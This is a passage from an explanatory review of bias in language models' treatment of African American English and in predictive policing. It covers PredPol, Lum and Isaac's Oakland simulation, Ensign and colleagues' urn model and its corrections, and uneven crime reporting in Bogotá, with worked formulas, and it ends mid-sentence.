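*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, they rated tweets in African American English (AAE) less favorably on nearly every trait. The gap in articulateness was 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, while the gap in determination was negligible.

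The gaps generally grew when the models were given both versions side by side. In DeepSeek-V3 they grew by about half on average, though some Llama models did not show the increase consistently. Using a model to rank job applicants involves this kind of comparison, so tests that use one text at a time may underestimate the problem.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt often made the bias worse, which they present as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues' results. But the tests differed, because Hofmann and colleagues named a person's race, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect of a tweet that the model could still read. A model could have learned to speak well of Black people and still rate a tweet's grammar lower when told its dialect. The models also rated the tweets, not their authors, so a low score for sophistication may partly reflect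 informal writing.

The researchers then tried to correct Llama 3.1 8B by training it to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model saw one tweet at a time, this narrowed the gap on about half of the traits but widened it on others. Results were even less consistent when it compared tweets side by side.

Steering has done better on a narrower task. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) covers six open models with 14 to 70 billion weights, including Google's Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 3.1, both from 2025. The researchers gave each model the start of an AAE tweet and asked it to choose between two continuations. In the final test, the models chose the AAE continuation only 30% to 44% of the time. The researchers then averaged the difference in activations between AAE and standard versions of the same text to get a direction for the dialect,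 and steered the models along it. This raised the share to between 50% and 66%, a much larger gain than fine-tuning produced. Five of the six models stayed almost as good at predicting standard English.

The same models labelled the sentiment of 13% to 48% of posts differently depending on dialect, even after the researchers excluded posts whose label changed between two AAE versions. The different labels were not necessarily more negative, and the two models with the highest rates were also inconsistent when both versions were in AAE. The study did not test whether steering makes a model fairer to AAE speakers when it recommends people for jobs.

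Researchers have found similar biases in other languages. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), models showed significant bias on every trait except friendliness, and the direction was the same for all the dialects tested. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) covers a variety of Dutch that young people from many ethnic backgrounds use. One of its tests measures whether models pair words and names in stereotypical ways, with a maximum score of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 0.80, while the smaller Qwen3-30B showed minimal bias. The larger and newer models generally had the strongest bias. Hofmann and colleagues had similarly found that covert prejudice grew with model size. However, a model that can complete a stereotype on request won't necessarily act on it.

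Dialect bias has clearly outlasted the models in which Hofmann and colleagues found it, but it is less clear how much it affects important decisions. The figures on convictions and death sentences come from models released between 2019 and 2023, and neither Barnhart and colleagues nor Kondapally and colleagues repeated those tests. It would also be useful to run the matched-guise test on Li and colleagues' models, because their study measured how offensively the models wrote but not how they judged people. Training on 4chan posts could therefore have left a prejudice that neither steering nor DPO removed.

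## Oakland: a crime forecast trained on drug arrests

Crime-forecasting software can send extra patrols to Black neighbourhoods without using any data on race, just as a language model can treat speakers of African American English worse when nothing in its prompt mentions race. The best-known demonstration is a simulation of Oakland, California, using the algorithm behind PredPol, a forecasting product that grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles. About 60 American police departments were using PredPol in 2016. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

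### How PredPol's algorithm works

After a burglary, another one nearby is more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. PredPol's developers therefore adapted a model from seismology. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, published the version that they tested with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. It divides the map into boxes 150 metres square, about the size of a city block, and estimates the rate of crime in each box *r* at time *t*:

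λᵣ(*t*) = μᵣ + Σ θω · exp(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

The sum covers all the earlier incidents on record in that box, and *t*ᵢ is the time of incident *i*. The other symbols are:

- μᵣ, the background rate, which is the box's usual level of crime apart from any aftershocks
- θ, the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off
- ω, the speed at which the extra risk fades

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.05 incidents a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. Police have recorded two burglaries there, one 2 days ago and one 10 days ago. Since θω is 0.03, today's rate is

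0.05 + 0.03 × exp(−0.2) + 0.03 × exp(−1) = 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.011 = 0.086

or about one incident every 12 days. If nobody had reported the more recent burglary, the rate would be 0.061, or one every 16 days.

The background rate also comes from the records. The software estimates how likely each incident is to be an aftershock of an earlier one, uses the results to update μ, θ and ω, and repeats this until the values settle. In the example, a new incident today would count as 58% background (0.05 ÷ 0.086) and 42% aftershock. A recorded incident therefore adds a burst of risk to the forecast that soon fades, and also raises the background rate for as long as it stays in the data, which was a year in Mohler and colleagues' trials.

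In those trials, the software updated its estimates at 4 a.m. every day and mapped the 20 highest-scoring boxes in each police division. Officers visited these boxes when they had time. The software received only the date, time, type and address of each crime. The company argued that leaving out race ruled out the civil rights violations seen with other predictive systems.

But in a segregated city, an address can reveal a lot about race, and the formula doesn't account for where police have been patrolling. Unlike aftershocks, which seismometers record whether or not anyone expected them, many crimes are recorded only if an officer sees them. As Ensign and colleagues put it, PredPol predicts where incidents will be reported or discovered, not where crime will happen.

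### Two maps of drug crime

To find out how skewed police records are, researchers need another measure of crime in the same neighbourhoods. Victim surveys rarely provide one, because they produce national figures. For drugs, however, some health surveys ask people about their own use. *To predict and serve?* (2016), by the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac, used one to check the Oakland police's records of drug crimes. Lum and Isaac worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a research organisation in San Francisco.

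As Whitcher explains in *Quantifying Injustice*, Lum and Isaac started with a synthetic population, a set of imaginary residents who statistically match the real ones. Each had a sex, age, race, household income and home location, in line with the 2010 census. Lum and Isaac then used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate the probability that someone with a given profile had used illegal drugs in the past year, and randomly made each resident a user or a non-user according to that probability.

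The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city and similar for all racial groups, at around 15%. Some areas had more users mainly because more people lived there. In police records, however, drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and along International Boulevard. These two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Ensign and colleagues reused the data and published figures for a few regions. The region with the most drug incidents had 609 on record, and a randomly chosen one had 7. Their estimated drug use was 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. The first region therefore had 87 times as many recorded incidents but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use, so relative to estimated use, police had recorded about 56 times as much drug crime there.

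### Where the patrols would have gone

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records to produce a forecast for every day of 2011, and counted how often it would have flagged each square of the map for extra patrols. The algorithm mostly chose places that were already overrepresented in the records. Black people would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at about 1.5 times the white rate. Low-income households would also have been targeted more often than richer ones. These figures are based on where patrols would have gone and don't show whom officers would have stopped.

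Lum and Isaac conclude that the algorithm reinforces the bias in the records. This part of their study shows that the algorithm failed to correct the bias, but not that it made the bias worse, because they compared the forecast with estimated drug use rather than with the skew in the records. A simple map of past drug incidents might have sent officers to much the same places. Lum more or less accepts this. "The algorithm did exactly what we asked," she said in Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. She would still rather police used pins on a map, because everyone can see what the pins stand for, while software makes the same choice of targets look scientific.

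### When patrols find more crime

Lum and Isaac first assumed that extra patrols would not change the number of crimes on record. They then dropped this assumption. Whenever the algorithm targeted a location, they increased the number of crimes observed there that day by 20% and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts.

They compared the predicted crime rate in targeted places with the rate elsewhere. Adding the extra crimes made the ratio between the two rise above the one based on the original records, and the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it was already targeting.

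This is a feedback loop, but probably not a runaway one. As Lum and Isaac describe it, their rule adds 20% to the crimes that Oakland's police actually recorded each day, so even a square that the algorithm targeted every day would end up with only 20% more recorded incidents than in the original data. Ensign and colleagues' proof of runaway feedback concerns a more extreme case, in which police record only what their patrols discover.

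The 20% is also an assumption, and the simulation leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, the targeted squares would have fewer incidents, which would weaken or even reverse the loop. The loop's strength in a real city would depend on which is larger, the increase in recorded crime from patrols or the decrease from deterrence.

Lum and Isaac give a real example of a similar loop outside policing. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches, and it consistently predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people blame a change in Google's recommendations, which had begun suggesting flu-related searches to people who weren't ill. The data then included searches that Google itself had prompted, and these looked like signs of flu.

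### "PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime"

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected that the company didn't use drug arrests. In Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), he said it used reports of crimes such as break-ins, robberies and assaults, which he considered more objective.

HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that the article had simplified its description of the Oakland data, which included not only arrests but also reports of drug crime that led to no arrest or citation. Lum and Isaac had picked drug crime because they could compare the police records with the health survey. They meant their argument to apply to any model that uses police records without correcting for how police collect them, and they expected other reasonable models to make very similar predictions from the same data.

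MacDonald's objection also didn't hold for all of PredPol's customers. In a July 2012 email to San Francisco's police, a company salesman listed "drug crime" among the crimes PredPol predicted, according to Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013). The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that four agencies had used PredPol to predict drug crimes between 2018 and 2021. One of them, in Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 such predictions, The Markup (2021) reported in a companion article. MacDonald said the company advised agencies not to include offences that depend on officers' discretion, such as drug crimes, but left the decision to them. Piscataway's police chief didn't remember any such advice.

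Still, the objection limits what the Oakland results can show about burglary or car theft. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, point out that most place-based systems use crimes that the public reports. Any feedback would then draw patrols towards places where residents are asking for help. Brantingham and Mohler helped develop PredPol, so they have a stake in the question. But the three researchers also write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or crimes that depend on officers' discretion.

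PredPol's developers and their critics largely agree about drug records but disagree about how far to trust crime reports from the public. HRDAG argues that these reports are skewed too, because some communities report more of their crime than others. The Oakland study can't settle this, since it covered only drug crime.

### Drug use at home and arrests in the street

The health survey measures who uses drugs, and the synthetic population places them at home. To map drug crime from these, Lum and Isaac had to assume that people commit drug offences where they live, as HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) acknowledges. Critics objected that people also buy, carry and use drugs elsewhere.

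HRDAG answers that about 65% of the incidents in the data involved possession, not dealing, and that research suggests most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs. This is only a partial answer. Officers seldom see what people do indoors, so they will record possession mostly in public places, even when the drugs are used elsewhere. A neighbourhood with an open-air drug market could therefore have many recorded incidents even if police patrolled the whole city evenly. Uneven patrols would not be the only reason the records are a poor guide to drug crime overall, because the records would also miss most of what happened in private.

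Dealing alone can't explain the gap between the two regions in Ensign and colleagues' figures. If 65% of the 609 incidents in the busiest region were for possession, that region had about 396 possession incidents, compared with at most 7 in the other.

Another weakness of the estimate is that the method itself produces part of its evenness. Lum and Isaac applied national rates to each resident's demographic profile, so they could not have detected a neighbourhood where people used more drugs than similar people elsewhere. People may also lie in surveys, although they have less reason to lie to health researchers than to the police. But these errors would have to be very large to account for the records. With use at around 15%, a neighbourhood where every resident used drugs would have less than seven times the estimated number of users. The gap in the records is about 56-fold, so residents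 there would also have to use drugs much more often, or in places where police were much more likely to see them.

Only some of the study's conclusions depend on this estimate. Without it, the study would have no evidence that Oakland's records misrepresented drug crime, or that the patrols would have targeted Black people out of proportion to their drug use. The twofold difference in targeting would remain, because it comes from the police records and the census. The feedback loop would remain too, because, as HRDAG points out, even perfectly representative records will become unrepresentative if patrols find extra crime wherever the algorithm sends them.

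### Did Oakland ever use it?

Eticas Foundation's *Predictive Policing Oakland, California* states that the city's police adopted a PredPol algorithm in 2015 to predict drug crimes. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the entry takes its findings from Lum's work, which describes a simulation. The Markup also notes that her study used no actual PredPol predictions.

Local reporting explains how the confusion could have arisen. According to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, Tim Birch, the police department's head of research and planning, persuaded the mayor in January 2015 to set aside $150,000 over two years for the software. Paul Figueroa, the assistant chief, argued against it because it might subject certain neighbourhoods to disproportionate scrutiny. Birch came to agree and withdrew the request that April. He thought the software might reduce crime but could also lead to more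 disproportionate stops of minorities, and that the public would easily see it as racial profiling.

The money seems to have stayed in the budget after the police changed their minds. Oakland North reported in November 2016 that the city had allocated $75,000 to predictive policing software for 2016–17, half the original sum, but had not acquired PredPol. The chair of the city's privacy commission said at the time that the city might still acquire it. In January 2021 the city council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

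## Why patrols keep returning: the urn model and its correction

Lum and Isaac's simulation followed one algorithm through one year of Oakland's records, so it couldn't show where such a feedback loop ends up in the long run. Ensign and colleagues worked that out by modelling the software as an urn of coloured balls, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. They proved that, with two districts, every patrol can end up in one even when the other has almost as much crime. They also used the urn to design a correction that discards some of the crimes patrols discover.

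### How the urn works

The model city has two districts, A and B, and one police officer. The urn holds one ball for each crime on record, in one colour for A and another for B. Each day has three steps:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. The colour decides which district to patrol.
2. The officer discovers a crime there with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate, *a* in district A or *b* in district B.
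3. If there was a discovery, the officer adds a ball of that district's colour.

The share of A balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day. Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols to end up proportional to crime, so that a district with 60% of the crime gets 60% of the visits.

The model makes two assumptions that favor the police. Officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and they choose districts by random draw, whereas PredPol always picked the boxes with the highest scores. If the model still misallocates patrols under these assumptions, the feedback loop itself must be the cause.

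### When both districts have the same crime rate

Suppose the crime rates are equal and the urn starts with 10 balls for A and 30 for B. The next new ball has a 1 in 4 chance of being an A ball, which would raise A's share to 11/41. Otherwise the share falls to 10/41. The average of the two outcomes is

1/4 × 11/41 + 3/4 × 10/41 = 1/4

which is exactly where the share started. Nothing pulls it towards the correct value of one half. Chance moves it up and down, but each new ball matters less as the urn fills, and eventually the share settles.

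A's share of the balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, Beta(*n*, *m*), where *n* and *m* are the starting numbers of A and B balls. The probability of ending near a share *x* is proportional to *x*ⁿ⁻¹(1 − *x*)ᵐ⁻¹. With one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, so the officer has a 1 in 5 chance of ending up spending more than 90% of the time in one district or the other. With 10 A balls and 30 B balls, A's final share averages 25%, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

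A larger set of starting records makes the outcome more predictable without making it more accurate. With Oakland's drug records, the urn would start with 609 balls for the busiest region and 7 for the randomly chosen one. If the two regions had equal crime rates, the share of patrols sent to the busiest region would settle at about 98.9%, give or take half a percentage point.

### When one district has slightly more crime

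Now let the crime rates be 10% in A and 11% in B, and start with an even urn. Over 1,000 days split equally between the districts, the officer would discover about 50 crimes in A and 55 in B. So B gets 52.4% of the new balls, which is also its correct share of patrols. But the urn doesn't stop there, because the extra balls bring extra visits. Once B has 52.4% of the balls, it gets 54.8% of the new ones. In general, if B's share is *s*, its share of the new balls is

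0.11*s* / (0.11*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*))

This is larger than *s* for every value of *s* between 0 and 1. When *s* is 90%, it is 90.8%, and when *s* is 99%, it is 99.1%. B's share can stop rising only at 100%, and Ensign and colleagues proved that it gets there with probability 1. The starting records affect how long this takes, but not which district's share reaches 100%.

It can take a very long time, though. *Asymptotic properties of a multicolored random reinforced urn model* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier results on how fast such urns converge. After *n* days, the number of visits to the district with less crime grows roughly as *n* raised to the power of the ratio of the two rates, here 10/11. Its share of visits therefore shrinks as *n*⁻¹ᐟ¹¹, and each halving takes about 2,000 times as many days as have already passed. Starting from 100 balls of each colour and ignoring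 chance, one officer would need about 370 years to reach a 60/40 split. A city with hundreds of patrols a day would get there much sooner, but a one-point difference in crime rates still has only a weak effect.

The differences between regions were larger in Oakland. Ensign and colleagues used estimated drug use as the true crime rate, which gave 3.69 incidents a day in the busiest region, 2.82 in the second busiest and 2.36 in a randomly chosen one. They simulated the busiest region against each of the other two, with 1,000 runs of 1,000 days. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, they gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Patrols converged on the busiest region in both comparisons.

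Forgetting old records speeds up the loop because the urn stays small, so each new ball changes the proportions more. By a rough calculation, once the busiest region has most of the balls, the second busiest loses half of its remaining share about every 300 days. When crime rates are equal, forgetting also keeps the share from settling, and chance can eventually remove the last ball of one colour, after which the officer never visits that region again.

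With more than two districts, the one with the highest crime rate still ends up with all the patrols. Statisticians want this behaviour in some clinical trials, where Yang and colleagues note that the same urn assigns more and more patients to the better treatment. Concentrating on one option makes sense for finding the best one, but not for learning how much crime each district has.

### Adding residents' reports

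Residents' reports arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes. Let *w* be the weight the system gives to reported incidents and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to discovered ones. Ensign and colleagues assume that reports, like discoveries, match the true crime rates. If A's share of the balls is *x*, the expected additions each day are:

- for A: (1 − *w*)*xa* + *wa*
- for B: (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)*b* + *wb*

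The share stops moving when A's part of the new balls equals *x*, which means

(1 − *w*)*xa* + *wa* = *x* × [(1 − *w*)*xa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)*b* + *w*(*a* + *b*)]

This becomes simpler with two abbreviations. Let Δ = (1 − *w*)(*b* − *a*), the weighted difference in discovered crime, and *R* = *w*(*a* + *b*), the total weight of the reports. Rearranging gives

Δ*x*² − (Δ + *R*)*x* + *wa* = 0

For Oakland's two busiest regions with equal weights, Δ = 0.5 × (2.82 − 3.69) = −0.435, *R* = 0.5 × 6.51 = 3.255 and *wa* = 1.845. The equation is then

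−0.435*x*² − 2.82*x* + 1.845 = 0

One solution is negative, and the other is 0.599. In the urn model, the share of patrols sent to the busiest region therefore settles at 59.9%, but the correct share is 3.69 / 6.51, or 56.7%.

Ensign and colleagues show their results as charts. The figures below are worked from their equation and give the busiest region's share of patrols for different weights:

| Weight of reports | Against the second busiest region | Against the random region |
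|---|---|---|
| 100% (correct share) | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| 10% | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Reports shrink the error but don't remove it while discoveries have any weight. When the error is small, a simple approximation shows what it depends on. If *s* is the correct share, *a* / (*a* + *b*), then

*x* ≈ *s* − (Δ/*R*) × *s*(1 − *s*)

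This gives 60.0% and 66.2% for the two comparisons at equal weights, close to the exact answers. The error grows with the difference between the crime rates and with the weight of discoveries. If the rates are equal, Δ is zero and the urn settles on an even split, regardless of the initial records. Accurate reports can therefore undo a skew in those records, although the loop will still exaggerate any real difference in crime rates.

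The easiest way to avoid the error is to leave out discovered incidents. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, took a similar approach by forecasting crimes whose reporting depends less on whether police are nearby. The paper warns that loops are still possible with victimless crimes such as drug offences.

PredPol's algorithm can produce a feedback loop even where an urn model that includes reported crimes would converge on the right answer. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) simulated crimes spread evenly at random over 1,600 map cells. Each crime had about a 30% chance of being recorded without patrols, and patrols raised that chance. Hot spots appeared in the records by day 10, although no cell was more dangerous than another.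 No hot spots appeared when patrols had no effect on recording, and the effect was weak when most crimes were recorded without patrols.

Chapman and colleagues conclude that the choice of model can create a biased loop without biased data. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, object that the test without police records changed the data, not the model. The rule for assigning patrols probably mattered too. Any cell with a forecast at least two standard deviations above the average got the largest boost in recording, however small the standard deviation was. Such a rule turns small chance differences between cells into large differences in policing.

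### Throwing records away

In the original urn, A gains balls at a rate of *xa* and B at a rate of (1 − *x*)*b*, so each crime rate gets multiplied by the district's share of patrols. Ensign and colleagues remove this extra factor by having the officer draw a second ball after each discovery. The officer records the crime only if the second ball is the other colour. The rates become

- for A: *x* × *a* × (1 − *x*)
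- for B: (1 − *x*) × *b* × *x*

Both now contain the same factor, *x*(1 − *x*), so new balls arrive in the ratio of *a* to *b*. As they accumulate, the urn approaches the correct share.

If the districts have equal crime and 90% of patrols go to A, about 90 of every 100 discoveries will come from A and 10 from B. The officer keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves about 9 from each.

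Inverse propensity weighting makes the same correction without discarding any records: 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100. Ensign and colleagues point out that survey statisticians have used this idea since Horvitz and Thompson published their estimator in 1952, and that discarding records is a random version of it.

Weighting makes better use of the data, since discarding loses 82 of the 100 records in this example. With a 99/1 split, it would lose 98. But discarding doesn't require changing the forecasting software. A police department could filter the incidents before entering them, even into a commercial product whose code it can't see.

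If the urn also receives residents' reports, filtering the discoveries in this way and leaving the reports alone would be enough. Ensign and colleagues' procedure also gives extra weight to reports from the district the officer didn't visit. Under the model's assumptions, the two adjustments together overcorrect slightly. For Oakland's two busiest regions with equal weights, the share would settle at about 55.2% instead of 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues' simulations appeared to reach the correct share, but such a small gap would be easy to miss in noisy results.

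### Repairing PredPol

Ensign and colleagues then tried the filter on PredPol's algorithm, using the code and data from the Oakland study. Each simulated day, the algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted a crime rate for each of two regions. The simulation sent an officer to one region, chosen at random in proportion to the predicted rates, and the officer discovered crime there at the estimated rate of drug use. With the filter, the simulation added the day's discoveries to the training data with a probability equal to the unvisited region's share of the total predicted crime.

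Each version of the simulation ran 300 times, covering one year each time. Without the filter, the predictions varied wildly from run to run and did not approach the correct share, while with the filter they fluctuated around it. Adding residents' reports did not fix the unfiltered version, and the filtered version again appeared to converge on the correct share. The filtered predictions were still quite noisy, so a department's predictions could be some way off in any single year.

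The experiment shows that the filter works beyond the toy urn model, but it also changed how PredPol sends out patrols. Mohler and colleagues' trials did not choose patrol locations by lottery. If a department always patrols the same one of two districts, its chance of visiting the other is zero, so the filter discards every discovery, and weighting fails too. A department would have to add some randomness to its patrols before it could use either correction.

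### Where the correction breaks down

Ensign and colleagues expect their method to extend to many districts, though they warn of technical difficulties with very small probabilities. The rule of drawing a second ball doesn't work unchanged for more than two districts. Suppose three districts have equal crime and get 80%, 10% and 10% of the patrols. Out of 100 discoveries, a department following the rule would keep about 16 from the first district and 9 from each of the others. To get equal numbers, it would have to keep records in inverse proportion to visits, for example one in eight from the first district and all from the other two. In a city with thousands of boxes, some of which police rarely visit, the department would have to discard nearly everything or give a few records enormous weights.

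The correction also adjusts only for how often police visit a district, not for what they can see when they get there. If drug sales happen on the street in one district and indoors in the other, an officer might notice three times as many offences in the first even when crime is equal. The corrected urn would then send 75% of patrols there. Differences in reporting would skew its results in a similar way. Researchers have measured such differences in Bogotá, where victims in some places report a far smaller share of the crimes they suffer. Ensign and colleagues admit that their solutions might not work if crimes aren't discovered and reported accurately.

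Deterrence causes a different problem, because the urn model assumes that patrols have no effect on crime. If patrols prevent some crime, a district's crime rate depends on how many officers it already has, so the model has no fixed rate to learn. *Counterfactually Fair Dynamic Assignment* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2023) presents a model in which policing affects both arrests and serious crime. This model estimates each district's underlying level of criminal activity from past data, then chooses the allocation of officers that should leave the least serious crime.

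They tested it in a simulated city with 10 officers and two police beats. The beat with the larger minority population had an underlying crime level of 0.3, and the other had 0.7. An urn model updated with arrest data sent too many officers to the first beat, while their own method came close to the best possible allocation. The test favoured their method because the simulated data came from the same model the method assumes, and a real department would not know whether that model was right.

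### Should patrols be proportional to crime?

Semsar and colleagues interpret the results of that simulation as giving the first beat about 4.5 of the 10 officers, whereas a proportional rule would have given it 3. The answers differ because Mashiat and colleagues were trying to minimise serious crime, while Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols to be proportional to it.

In a footnote, Ensign and colleagues defend their goal of allocating officers in proportion to crime. They argue that this allocation will stop every crime if there are exactly enough officers to do so. Police departments rarely have that many officers, and when they don't, other goals become reasonable. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) proposes that someone who commits a crime should have the same chance of getting caught in every district.

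A hypothetical example shows how much these goals can differ. District A has 30 crimes every day. District B has 60 crimes on half of all days and none on the others, so its average is also 30. The city has 30 officers and must divide them between the districts the same way every day. Each officer can catch one criminal a day.

| Goal | Officers in A and B | Average caught per day | Chance of getting caught in A | Chance in B |
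|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols in proportion to crime | 15 and 15 | 22.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Catch as many as possible | 30 and 0 | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| Equal chance of getting caught | 10 and 20 | 20 | 33% | 33% |

The right allocation also depends on how officers find offenders. The example assumes that they go straight to a crime if there is one. Elzayn and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, in which officers stop people at random. Giving offenders an equal chance of being caught would then require assigning officers in proportion to each district's population, regardless of its crime rate. Their definition covers only people who have committed crimes, so it doesn't limit how often police stop innocent people, though such stops are a large part of the objection to concentrated patrols.

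### Learning without seeing every crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Decision making with limited feedback*, also looked for ways to learn while patrolling many districts at once. They tried to minimise the number of uncaught crimes, which police can't observe, and found that counting the officers who caught nobody was enough to do this.

In their example, four officers cover three districts that have 2, 1 and 4 crimes. If one officer goes to the first district and three go to the second, they catch two criminals, two officers are idle, and five crimes go uncaught. The link is simple arithmetic:

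uncaught crimes = total crimes − officers + idle officers

The total number of crimes and the number of officers don't depend on the allocation, so the allocation with the fewest idle officers also has the fewest uncaught crimes. Police can count idle officers without knowing the total number of crimes. This makes the task a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The learner must balance gathering information (exploration) against using what it already knows (exploitation).

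Existing bandit algorithms then guarantee a limit, for any number of districts, on how many more crimes go uncaught per day, on average, than under the best fixed allocation. Over *T* days, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, so halving it takes four times as many days. The guarantee holds even if crime rates change in the worst possible way, but it assumes that an officer in a district with enough crime always catches someone. It also doesn't ensure proportional patrols or equal chances of getting caught.

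Equal chances are much harder to guarantee, because if 10 officers in a district catch 10 criminals, there could have been 10 crimes or 100. Elzayn and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about how crime counts vary, a strict guarantee can require repeatedly sending each district one officer for every two residents, which no police force could do.

They avoided this by assuming that each district's daily crime count follows a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts of independent events. The average alone determines the distribution, so an algorithm can estimate how often there are 100 crimes from days when there are only a few. Under this assumption, their algorithm provably overcomes the feedback loop. To keep officers in every district, it starts with an even allocation and repeats the previous day's allocation whenever the new plan would send nobody to some district.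 In tests on crimes reported to Philadelphia's police between 2006 and 2016, the counts fitted the Poisson distribution well and the algorithm converged quickly.

### Patrols that gather data

A department could also break the loop by choosing some patrols at random. If the officer in the urn model picked a district by a fair coin toss every day, the ratio of recorded crime between the districts would be accurate without any correction. Assigning every patrol at random would defeat the purpose of forecasting, but a department could assign a small share that way and estimate crime rates from those patrols alone. Every district would then have some chance of a visit, which the inverse weighting requires.

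Simulations support sending some police outside the predicted hot spots. She and her colleagues modelled 105 policing set-ups, varying the size of the hot spots and how much crime police discovered inside and outside them. The average unfairness score across the set-ups rose from 0.7% at the start to 21.5% at the end. The discovery rate outside the hot spots explained 69% of the variation in long-run unfairness, and a higher rate there made the outcome fairer. A higher discovery rate inside the hot spots made the outcome less fair, but that rate explained only about 5% of the variation.

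The fairer set-ups discovered fewer incidents overall. Switching from the set-up that found the most incidents to an intermediate one greatly improved fairness and missed only a few more incidents. Going further added little fairness and missed many more.

Conservationists face a similar choice when they plan patrols against poaching. *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (2020) describes routes on which rangers both find snares and collect data for predicting where the next ones will be. The paper treats this as a bandit problem too, and aims for good results in the short term as well as the long term, because rangers can't spend years exploring while poachers set traps.

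The number of random patrols a city needs depends on how small a difference it wants to detect. To distinguish a district where 10% of visits turn up a crime from one where 11% do, police would need about 7,500 random visits to each, enough to make the expected difference twice its standard error. A department that set aside 20 of its 200 daily patrols for these visits would take about two years. Distinguishing 10% from 20% would take only about 100 visits to each district, or ten days. Even a small programme could therefore expose a large error in the records fairly quickly, if officers are equally good at noticing crime in both places.

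## Bogotá and Baltimore: victims' reports and ordinary hot-spot policing

In the urn model, patrols settle at the right proportions if the software ignores what officers discover and learns only from accurate reports by residents. PredPol's chief executive said that his company's software already relied on reports of crimes such as break-ins and robberies. But in a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia, victims' reports also sent patrols to the wrong places, because victims in some districts are much less likely to call the police. Another possible defence of predictive policing is that a department without it would probably use ordinary hot-spot maps, which may be no fairer. In a simulation of Baltimore, Maryland, PredPol's algorithm was usually fairer than such maps, but its bias also tended to grow faster.

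### Whose crimes reach the records

American victims reported 63% of robberies to the police in 2018, 38% of simple assaults, and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults, according to survey figures cited by Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. Underreporting distorts a ranking of places only if the reporting rate differs from place to place.

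Brantingham (2018) notes in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* that white Americans leave more crime unreported than Black or Latino Americans do. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where the victim and attacker were both Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other pairings. But losing trust in the police can make people report less. In Milwaukee, residents became far less likely to report crimes, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, after the news covered police violence against an unarmed Black man.

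Police then decide which reports to record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives an example from Kensington, where police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, and racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. Middle-class residents were more likely to complain and to have their complaints recorded. So even a dataset made up entirely of victims' reports can contain police bias.

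### A simulated Bogotá

To test how uneven reporting affects a forecast, Akpinar and colleagues needed reporting rates for different parts of one city. The American survey doesn't publish these, but Bogotá's chamber of commerce does. It asks about 10,000 people across 19 urban districts whether they have been victims of crime that year and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims, depending on the district, and 13% to 33% of those victims had reported the crime.

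The researchers then built a city in which they knew about every crime:

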